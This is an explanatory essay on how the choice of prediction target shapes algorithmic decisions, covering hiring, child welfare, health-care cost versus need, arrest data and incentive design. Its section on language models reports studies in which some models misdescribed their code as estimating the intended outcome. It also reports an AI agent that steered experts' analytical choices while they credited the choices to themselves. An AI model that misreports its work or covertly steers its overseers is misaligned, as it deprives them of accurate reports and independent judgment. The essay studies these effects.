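### Three applicants for one job

"Job performance" is as vague as "lead quality". Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot say how to measure that, and so settles for applicants with high predicted sales. Suppose a software firm has one opening and three applicants, and its models predict every outcome perfectly.

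| Applicant | Sales in a full year | Chance of staying a year | Average client rating (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | $800,000 | 50% | 4.1 |
| Ben | $720,000 | 80% | 4.6 |
| Carla | $600,000 | 95% | 4.4 |

Which of the three applicants gets the job depends on the target. If the target is sales, the ranking is Ana, Ben, Carla. If it is one-year retention, the ranking is Carla, Ben, Ana. If it is client ratings, the ranking is Ben, Carla, Ana.

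Even after choosing sales as the target, the firm has to decide how to record people who quit partway through the year. If it leaves them out of the training data, the model predicts sales in a full year and Ana comes first. If it counts whatever each person sold before leaving, and those who quit do so after six months on average, Ana's expected sales fall to $600,000. Ben's are $648,000 and Carla's $585,000, so Ben gets the job. A data scientist could easily make this choice while cleaning the data, without realizing that it determines whom the firm hires.

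More data would not show which ranking is right, because every prediction in the example is already correct. The firm has to decide how much it cares about revenue, turnover and its clients.

The choice of target can also change which groups get hired. One-year retention, for instance, would count against any group whose members more often leave work to look after relatives. Passi and Barocas point out that an employer may pick a target that makes business sense but disadvantages one group, when another target would have served the business equally well and done less harm.

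### Risk with and without help

"Risk" is also ambiguous, though it sounds more precise than "performance". In the United States, a worker who takes a call on a child-welfare hotline decides whether to open an investigation, which may lead to services for the family. The worker wants to know how much danger the child is in. That could mean the risk if the agency does what it usually does for such families, or the risk if it does nothing.

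Past records directly give the first of these but not the second, because the agency's own decisions affected what happened. This problem is known as *decision dependency*.

In Zhang and Coston's notation, *X* is what the agency knows about a family and *Y* is the recorded outcome, such as another report to the hotline within six months. E[*Y* | *X*] is the average recorded outcome for families with those characteristics. *Y*(0) is the outcome a family would have had without intervention, and E[*Y*(0) | *X*] is its average for those same families.

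Suppose that families like family A have a 40 percent risk of a bad outcome without services and a 10 percent risk with them, and that the agency has helped 75 percent of them. Their recorded risk is

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%

Families like B have a 20 percent risk, and the agency has never helped any of them. A model trained on the records will rank B above A, even though A's risk without help is twice B's.

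Suppose there are 100 families of each type, the agency can help only 100 in total, and services would bring B's risk down to 10 percent. The model gives A a low priority because the agency's help used to work, so an agency that follows the model will help the B families. It can then expect 40 bad outcomes among the A families and 10 among the B families, or 50 in total. If it helps the A families instead, it can expect 10 and 20, or 30 in total.

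The usual remedy is to train the model only on families that received no services. Of every 100 families like A, 25 received no services, and 10 of those had a bad outcome, which gives the correct 40 percent. Statisticians can get the same answer by giving each unserved family a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, so that the 25 represent all 100. They can also include the past decision about services as an input to the model and set it to "no services" for every new prediction.

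All three methods depend on assumptions. *Conditional ignorability* means that, among families with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to help was unrelated to how the family would have fared without help. This assumption fails if hotline workers heard something alarming on the phone, did not write it down, and sent help to the worst cases. The unserved families would then be safer, and the estimate would be too low. No one can tell from the records alone whether this happened. *Overlap* means that some families of every type went without services. If the agency had helped every family like A, it would have no data on how such families do without help.

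Even risk without services may be the wrong target, because an agency that wants to do the most good needs to know how much each family would benefit. Services cut A's risk by 30 percentage points, but nobody knows what they would do for B, since no family like B has ever had them. The 10 percent in the example was an assumption. Prioritizing the families at highest risk can therefore call for a different target than prioritizing the families the agency can help most.

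### Language models that choose the target

Data scientists now often ask language models to write their modelling code. Zhang and Coston tested whether the models would detect decision dependency. They used 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. In each request, they described a problem, listed the columns in the data, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code.

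The problems came from a child-welfare hotline, a programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs, and job training. For the care programme, the intended target was a patient's costs without the programme. For job training, it was a person's earnings without the training. Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of the prompt with different amounts of guidance and sent each one to every model 30 times per data set. Another language model graded the code. In a check on the newer models, its grades matched a human grader's in 104 of 105 cases.

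The table shows how often the code used a suitable method for estimating the outcome without intervention.

| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
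| Formal target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Formal target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models nearly always wrote suitable code when given a plain description of the situation, which shows that they can apply the right statistics. Without that description, their performance was erratic. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote suitable code in all 30 of its job-training responses but in only 7 of 30 for child welfare. The job-training data come from a study that is famous among researchers who work on this problem, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included that literature.

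Models often described the problem but did not fix it. Without guidance, the newer models did this in 57 percent of child-welfare responses, 40 percent of health-care responses and 14 percent of job-training responses. In one case, a model trained a predictor on the earnings of everyone, enrolled or not, and explained that its predictions were not earnings without job training. Such warnings were common, appearing in 63 of the 86 child-welfare responses that described the problem without fixing it. The warnings are honest, but a hotline worker who sees only the score won't read them.

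When the prompt described the setting in plain words, with or without stating the target, about 8 percent of the older models' responses misdescribed the code or wrongly stated that it estimated the intended outcome, compared with only 2 of 1,350 responses from the newer models. Responses from both groups tended to leave out the assumptions. Even when the prompt specified training only on untreated cases, only 21 percent of suitable responses from the newer models included an assumption, as did 2 percent from the older ones.

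The results without guidance are less bad than they look, because those prompts never stated the intended target. A model asked to predict new hotline reports followed its instructions if it predicted them as recorded. The resulting error also varies in size. Only about 0.9 percent of the patients had enrolled in the care programme, so ignoring enrolment would change most of the predictions very little. Zhang and Coston also did not give the task to human analysts, who might have done no better. They do show that a language model may not supply an aim that the analyst left out.

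### Analysts who follow the agent

An expert who reviews a model's work could still catch a bad choice of target. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

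In one study, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, were asked to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of an AI agent. They had to make four analytical decisions and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip the participants did not know about determined which one the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option honestly.

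One of the decisions was which outcome to use. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the options as crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost. A programme that persuades farmers to buy more fertilizer could raise the first and lower the second.

Zhang and Coston found that participants followed the agent on 86 percent of the analytical decisions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For the choice of outcome, the figure was 92 percent. The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

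More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When participants justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, adds that the agent had usually stated its preference before the participant took a position, so it may have given participants a view more often than it changed one they already had. But when participants already had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 percent of the time.

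Both options in this trial were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error, and some participants may have found its argument convincing. The participants were also new to farming, and the agent had instructions to take a side. But an agent can favour some options without such instructions, and Cornelißen reports that one chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The coin flips in the trial pushed analysts in different directions, whereas in ordinary use an agent that nearly always favours the same outcome would push them all towards the same target.

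Expertise seems to offer some protection. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less of it.

### Clarifying the aim or replacing it

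Developers can reply that leaving an aim vague does not improve it. CarCorp's staff had long talked about lead quality, but they had to agree on what it meant once they wanted to predict it. A data scientist interviewed in *Measurement as Bricolage* needed a rule for deciding from clinical records whether a dog had diabetes, and the vets could not state one. The data scientist and a vet revised the rule over 20 to 30 rounds, each time looking for animals it had misclassified. They ended up with a definition that others could check and criticize.

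People may stop seeing the target as a stand-in and start to want the target itself. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. It happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. For example, a person may buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring mainly about their step count.

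Value capture differs from a Goodhart effect. When grades become a poor guide to students' promise, a college that still cares about promise can look for a better measure, but a college that has come to care only about grades has no reason to.

CarCorp may be an example of capture. A business analyst attributed the project's failure to the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, rather than the difficulty of defining a good lead. This is weak evidence, because the analyst was explaining the last thing the team had tried and may have cared about the dealers as much as ever. Passi and Barocas also say that the goal stayed recognizably similar throughout. The evidence would be stronger if the team had been satisfied with an accurate model of credit scores and never asked whether dealers got more business, but the project ended too early to show whether that would have happened.

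Two of the interviewees clearly did keep their aims in mind. One was building a tool to score student essays from one to six, and found that the model that did best on the standard accuracy measure almost never gave a six. Some students were rewriting an essay 30 or more times to try to get a perfect score, so the data scientist adopted a different measure. The other had a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy, but realized that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to screen everybody. The data scientist abandoned the project when nobody could solve this problem.

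Both of them could see the fault because they knew what the tool was for and checked it against that purpose. Naming a target is therefore more likely to clarify an aim if the team also writes the aim down separately, before it knows which outcomes are easy to predict. *Measurement as Bricolage* similarly recommends that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion, including validity, before they start trying out targets. Nobody has yet tested whether this works, but it would give a team grounds to stop when the only target it can predict is too far from what it wanted.

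## Testing a target: health-care cost and health need

A team needs a way to judge whether a target is too far from its aim, even when it can't observe the construct it wants to predict. For example, a hospital can't compare a patient's costs with their true need for care, because no record contains that need.

Health need isn't observed directly, but one way to test whether cost measures it well is to work out what else should be true if it did, and check that. For example, patients with equal predicted costs should be about equally ill. If they aren't, cost is a faulty measure of need. Social scientists have long tested measures of intelligence and social class in this way. A measure's *construct validity* is the degree to which it captures the construct it is said to measure, and Jacobs and Wallach apply this idea to predictive systems.

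### Six kinds of validity

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex conditions more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. Many of these algorithms predict each patient's future health-care cost, which the health systems use as a measure of need.

The simplest check is *face validity*, or whether the measurements look plausible. Cost passes as a measure of health need, since sick people generally use more care. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) calls this a very weak requirement. Passing it is little evidence that a measure is valid, although failing it is a good reason to drop the measure.

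*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Cost has poor content validity as a measure of health need because it depends on how easily patients can get care as well as on how ill they are. Even without data, a developer can see that if two people have the same illness but one can't take time off work to see a doctor, that person's bills will be lower.

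A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with established measures of the same construct. Cost does fairly well on this check, because sicker patients cost more on average. But the check depends on the quality of the other measure. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost, so the comparison could not reveal a fault in cost as a measure of health need.

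*Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not capture unintended constructs. To meet this standard, cost should be related to race only as much as illness is. Jacobs and Wallach point out that only 18 percent of the patients one cost-based algorithm selected were Black, although large racial health disparities might lead us to expect the opposite pattern. That figure is weak evidence by itself because Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than White patients. Whether 18 percent is too low depends on how ill the patients were.

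*Predictive validity* is how well a measure predicts other things that should be related to the construct. Testing it is different from testing a cost model on new cost data. Coston and colleagues give an example from child welfare, where the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores the risk that a child will be placed in foster care. Researchers found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later, and argued that placement was therefore a reasonable proxy for harm. An equivalent test for a cost-based algorithm would check its scores against patients' blood pressure or blood sugar.

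Finally, *consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure. If patients who got too little care in the past receive low scores, using the algorithm will direct extra help away from them too. Data can reveal this effect, but people still have to decide whether it is acceptable.

Jacobs and Wallach also list a seventh kind, hypothesis validity, which overlaps with predictive validity. They treat all seven as matters of degree, and they separate validity from *reliability*, which means getting similar results each time if nothing has changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests the measure was unreliable. Insurance claims record costs much more consistently, but a consistent measure can still be wrong.

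### Equal scores, unequal illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but the researchers had this one's inputs, target and scores, along with the medical records of the patients it had scored. By industry estimates, health systems apply algorithms of this type to about 200 million Americans a year, and this one is among the largest.

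The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, all of whom had insurance. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total cost in the following year. It did not use race. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

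Obermeyer and colleagues first compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. A count of conditions is a crude measure, and it depends partly on whether doctors diagnosed them. But laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

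They then checked the scores against cost, and the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore *calibrated* on cost, meaning a given score corresponded to about the same average cost in both groups. A developer who tested the algorithm only on its target would have found almost no racial bias.

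Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 less a year on average. Even with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same cost and get the same score. This is label bias, which a more accurate cost model would not remove.

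Simple averages would have hidden the bias, which appears only in comparisons between patients with the same illness or the same score. Black patients cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540) and had slightly higher scores, because they were considerably sicker.

The study documents the difference in spending better than it explains it. Black patients had lower surgical and specialist costs but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests they got less routine care and more care in a crisis. Obermeyer and colleagues propose several possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudice. To close the gap in care, a hospital would need to know which of these matter most, but it could choose patients more fairly without knowing.

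### How many patients the target affected

The study's best-known figure is that the Black share of automatically identified patients would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent without the bias. This figure comes from a simulation that used no new model. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They measured illness by the conditions patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly attributes the increase to changing the target from cost to illness.

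In a separate experiment, the researchers tested new targets by training three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and evaluating them on the rest. One model predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

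| Target | Their share of total costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new group also accounted for about 40 percent more of the chronic illness and almost as much of the avoidable cost. The health system would mainly lose accuracy in finding the patients with the highest total bills, which matters only if it wants to find them.

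Doctors made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2 percent. It would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

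The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the target, combining predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. When the paper came out, they were planning to include a better version in a future release.

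*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a similar pattern with a different statistic. High-risk Black and White patients differed significantly when the high-risk group was defined by either total or avoidable costs, but not when it was defined by chronic conditions.

Guidance on health data has begun to address this problem. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, calls for documentation that states who chose each label and identifies labels with a high risk of bias. One of its examples of a proxy is cost used to represent need. Such documentation would help a developer who hasn't thought about the difference between cost and need, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using the label.

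None of these results shows that a new target makes patients healthier. Health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra help, but some very sick patients may already get all the help a nurse can give.

### A poor measure or a different aim

Most accounts of the study treat the choice of cost as a mistake. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024), for example, says the choice reflects "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how costs relate to needs. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises another possibility, that the health system wanted to reduce its costs, whoever benefited. If so, the target matched the aim, and the objection is to the aim rather than to the choice of target.

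The evidence is mixed. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, which supports the first diagnosis. But Obermeyer and colleagues also say the programme existed at least partly to reduce costs. Its patients were on risk-based contracts, which give a health system a financial reason to limit spending.

Total cost is a questionable target even for saving money. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that only wanted savings would do better to predict avoidable costs. Black patients would then also have made up 21.0 percent of the top group, rather than 14.1 percent. So cost-cutting alone doesn't explain the choice of total cost very well, unless the developer was careless about that aim too.

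The manufacturer's willingness to change the target also suggests a mistake, but only weakly, because the manufacturer was responding to researchers who were about to publish, and the new target still included cost. The manufacturer's motives may also differ from those of the health systems that buy its product.

Better evidence would come from how a health system judges its programme. If managers report savings to their board and never measure patients' health, savings are probably the aim. Contracts and tender documents could also show what the buyer asked for. The most direct test would be to offer the health system a target that finds sicker patients but saves less money. It should accept if it had been trying to measure need and did so badly, and refuse if it wanted savings.

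The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If cost was a poor measure of need, data scientists can fix the problem by changing the target, as Obermeyer and colleagues recommend. If the aim was to save money, the health system has little reason to adopt the new target and may drop it when budgets are tight. The remedy would then have to change the health system's incentives or the rules it follows, for example through the way insurers pay it or through regulation. Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI says the algorithm broke no regulator's rule, so a health system that preferred the old target could apparently have kept it.

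Both diagnoses can also be partly true. A hospital may want healthier patients and lower bills, and total cost may have seemed a good enough target for both goals.

### Arrest as a measure of crime

Arrest is harder to test as a target because there is no equivalent of a blood test to show whether someone committed a crime. Arrest records leave out crimes that nobody reported or solved, and they include people who did nothing wrong.

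Arrests are a biased label for offending because the police look harder in some places than in others. If they missed crimes at random, arrests would understate everyone's offending in the same proportion, and the ranking of groups by risk would not change. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research on drug dealing in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than White people who did, because the police concentrated on certain areas.

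This problem affects the best-known dispute about COMPAS, the risk score that some American courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica found that the score wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and White defendants with high-risk ratings reoffended at similar rates. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the two sides had different ideas of fairness. But both counted reoffending by arrests, so neither could tell from its calculations whether arrests were a good measure of crime.

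Critics of fairness rules for algorithms often say that the rules make predictions less accurate and so endanger the public. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that this loss of accuracy is measured against biased rearrest data, so fairer models may not be worse at predicting crime. This is a good objection to the critics' evidence. However, they also say that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, which makes it just as hard to prove that a fairer model predicts crime better.

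Even perfect crime records might be the wrong prediction target for the police. Predicting where crimes will happen is different from reducing them, according to the textbook chapter. Officers sent to the predicted places may just observe more crimes and make more arrests. To reduce crime, the police would need experiments to learn how much their presence deters it.

### When an extra predictor makes a model worse

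Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that giving a model more information can do harm when the target is biased, because information that improves the prediction of arrests may worsen the prediction of crime. Developers usually give a model all the data they have, on the assumption that it will use whatever helps and can ignore the rest.

Suppose two areas have identical populations. In each, half the residents have an 80 percent chance of committing an offence in any year and the other half have a 20 percent chance. The police arrest half of the offenders in area A, where they patrol heavily, and a tenth of those in area B. One model predicts next year's arrests from last year's arrests alone, and another also uses the area.

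| Resident | True chance of offending | Predicted chance of arrest, area left out | Predicted chance of arrest, area included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area A, arrested last year | 68% | 29% | 34% |
| Area A, not arrested | 44% | 12% | 22% |
| Area B, arrested last year | 68% | 29% | 7% |
| Area B, not arrested | 49% | 12% | 5% |

The model that includes the area is right about arrests in every row. But it rates a resident of area A with a clean record as three times as risky as a resident of area B who was arrested, although the second person is much more likely to offend. The model without the area ranks these two people correctly. A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour in area A than in area B, because the police in area A catch more of the people who offend often.

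The general result concerns squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and what really happens. Take people who are alike on everything the model already uses. Let *V* be how much the model's predictions for them vary once it has the extra information, and let *C* be the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. Averaged over all such groups of people,

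change in squared error = *V* − 2*C*

If the target is the true outcome, *C* equals *V*, so the extra information reduces the error by *V*. With a biased target, *C* can be less than half of *V*, and the error then rises. It always rises if *C* is zero or negative and the extra information changes the predictions. In the example, *C* is zero among residents with an arrest and negative among those without one.

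This gives a practical rule for a single extra predictor that enters the model in a simple linear way. A developer should leave it out if, all else equal, it is unrelated to crime or is related to arrests and crime in opposite directions. The developer can check the relation to arrests in the data but must make an assumption about the relation to crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They had real data on each person's age, past arrests, later arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district, but they had to simulate actual offending under a range of assumptions about how it relates to the district. Whether a model should include the district depends on which assumption is true. The simulation shows how the problem could arise with realistic data, but not how often real courts face it. Many existing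 tools already leave location out.

Even without the area, the remaining data is still biased. Past arrests reflect where the police patrol, and residents of area A are five times as likely to have been arrested. The rule applies only if the errors are systematic. If arrests differed from crime only by random noise, more information would generally help.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

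Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with using cost as the target after health systems had used the algorithm on millions of people. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test that a developer could run before an algorithm is used. The developer chooses some *permissible proxies*, which are reasonable stand-ins for the true construct, such as health need, and an *impermissible proxy*, which the score should not be predicting. The test checks whether the score predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one, so the developer doesn't have to measure the construct itself.

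Coston's main example is a model that predicts whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median, using the student's LSAT score and undergraduate grades. The permissible proxies are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible proxy is race, recorded as White or non-White, or gender. The test has five steps:

1. Set aside some of the data and use it to convert the model's score into a probability for each of the four outcomes. The same score might mean a 60 percent chance of good grades and a 95 percent chance of passing the bar.
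2. For each remaining student, calculate how wrong each of the four probabilities was. Coston mainly uses log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.
3. Rank the four errors for each student, with 1 for the best-predicted outcome and 4 for the worst.
4. Average the rank of the impermissible proxy over all students. If the score predicted all four outcomes equally well, the average would be 2.5.
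5. Shuffle the four errors within each student many times to see how high an average could arise by chance. The model passes if the real average is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

If there is only one permissible proxy, the developer directly compares the two errors for each student. The standard for passing is stricter when there are several models or several impermissible proxies, because repeated attempts make passing by chance more likely.

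The law school model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7 percent of students, but not for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. Coston also tested a model trained to prevent a second model, called an adversary, from predicting race. That model did not pass for race either.

According to Coston, failing to pass the test is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to detect a real difference. A developer should first collect more data and, if the result persists, reconsider the target and the model's purpose, not keep adjusting the model until it passes. A valid model's score may also be related to race, because past inequality may have linked race to the true construct.

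The race result also calls for caution because 93 percent of students in these data are White. A score with no information would give every student a 93 percent chance of being White and a 50 percent chance of above-median first-year grades. For every White student, the guess about race would be closer to the truth than the guess about first-year grades. It would also be closer than the guess about final grades if those are split near the middle too, so race would have an average rank of at most about 2.1 and the uninformative score would fail. Coston converts scores into probabilities to remove the effect of such differences, but that does not remove this one, which may explain why even the model trained to hide race failed.

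The original model probably does track race closely, but the better evidence for this is a measure that does not depend on how common each outcome is. Given one White and one non-White student, the model scores the White student higher 89 percent of the time. Given one student with above-median first-year grades and one without, it ranks them correctly only 63 percent of the time. A fairer test might compare how much the score improves on guessing from each outcome's overall frequency.

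Coston also applied the test to COMPAS scores, with rearrest as the only permissible proxy. The scores narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. They clearly failed the test for age under 25, so it could not establish that COMPAS does more than identify young defendants. The frequency problem may also have affected the age result, since fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25.

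Even if COMPAS had passed, that would not have shown that it predicts crime, because the test assumes that rearrest is a reasonable proxy for crime. The test also compares outcomes rather than groups. A care-management score could pass because it predicts illness much better than it predicts race, even if Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

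## When the developer's interest sets the target

A target can measure exactly what its developer wants and still lead to decisions that other people object to. Tests of construct validity do not detect this problem because they check whether a target captures what the developer means to predict.

According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, critics object to an institution's aim more often because pursuing it hurts other people than because they think it is bad for the institution itself. For example, a health system might use a cost-predicting algorithm only to save money, or a police department might want to issue more tickets.

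### When higher accuracy does harm

Imagine an insurer with 1,000 patients who all need a treatment. It is worth $15,000 to each patient and costs the insurer $10,000 per patient. If the insurer refused to pay, 400 patients would appeal and win, and for each of them the insurer would have to pay for the treatment plus $20,000 in legal costs and penalties. The other 600 would give up and go without the treatment.

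If the insurer can't tell these patients apart, refusing everyone saves $6 million on the 600 but costs an extra $8 million on the 400, so it pays for all the treatments. If it buys a model that predicts perfectly who will appeal, it refuses the 600 and saves $6 million, while those patients lose treatment worth $9 million. The model makes no errors and its target is what the insurer wants to know, but the patients would have been better off with a useless model. Even a mediocre model could harm patients, because refusing a patient is profitable whenever the chance of an appeal is below one in three.

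Accuracy has this effect only where the two aims conflict. Suppose that the correlation between score and target is *a*, the correlation between target and the public's goal is *c*, and the score is related to the goal only through the target. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before,

average goal of the top 3 percent = 2.27 × *a* × *c*

Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this average from −0.34 to −0.61 if *c* is −0.3, but raises it from 0.34 to 0.61 if *c* is +0.3. A bank and its borrower usually both lose when a loan goes unpaid, so better predictions of repayment can help both, even if the bank cares only about its own money.

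### What a distorted reward achieves

Economists first encountered this problem with employees. In his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr blamed managers' fascination with simple numerical standards and their habit of rewarding whatever is most visible. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes later cases, including one at Sears, which paid its car-repair mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

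Some schemes of this kind work well. When a firm that installs car windshields began paying workers by the piece, output rose, partly because the change attracted more productive workers. Gibbons cautions that not every job is so narrowly defined or so easy to monitor.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the burden on a worker depends on the total attention given to all tasks, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. They prove that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work.

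Suppose a teacher works four hours for a fixed wage and divides them evenly between reasoning and drill. An hour of reasoning gives the pupils a benefit of 3 and raises test scores by 1, while an hour of drill gives them a benefit of 1 and raises scores by 3. The total benefit to the pupils is 8, and scores rise by 8. If the school introduces a bonus for scores, the teacher switches entirely to drill. Scores then rise by 12, but the benefit to the pupils falls to 4.

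Gibbons works through a version in which a reward can also increase the total amount of work. Let *a*₁ be the teacher's effort on reasoning and *a*₂ the effort on drill. Then

benefit to pupils = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂

test score = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂

cost of effort = ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂²

In this example *f* = (3, 1) and *g* = (1, 3). If the school pays a bonus of *b* per point, the teacher chooses *a*₁ = *bg*₁ and *a*₂ = *bg*₂, because at those levels the bonus from a little more effort just covers its cost. The surplus, which is the benefit minus the cost of effort, is

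surplus = *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|²

Here *f*·*g* means *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂, and |*g*| is the length of *g* drawn as an arrow. The surplus is largest when *b* equals (|*f*|/|*g*|) cos θ, where θ is the angle between *f* and *g*, and it is then ½|*f*|² cos²θ. A school that could reward the real benefit directly would get ½|*f*|², so the best reward based on test scores achieves a fraction cos²θ of that surplus.

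With these numbers, *f*·*g* is 6 and both arrows have a squared length of 10, so cos θ is 0.6 and the share is 36 percent.

| Reward | Effort on reasoning | Effort on drill | Test score | Benefit | Cost of effort | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real benefit, paid in full | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 per point (best *b*) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 per point | 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
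| 1.5 per point | 1.5 | 4.5 | 15 | 9 | 11.25 | −2.25 |

Test scores are the same in the top two rows, but pupils gain almost three times as much in the first. Raising the bonus further still raises scores, but once it exceeds 1.2 per point, the burden of the extra effort outweighs all its benefits.

The result assumes that the bonus is a fixed amount per point, that the teacher does not mind risk, and that without a bonus the teacher does nothing. It also assumes that spending more time on drill does not make reasoning more tiring to teach. Gibbons points out that this last assumption rules out tasks that compete for attention, which is the case Holmstrom and Milgrom study. Their approach is less favourable to bonuses, because a bonus can steer a teacher towards the test and away from useful work the teacher already does for a fixed wage.

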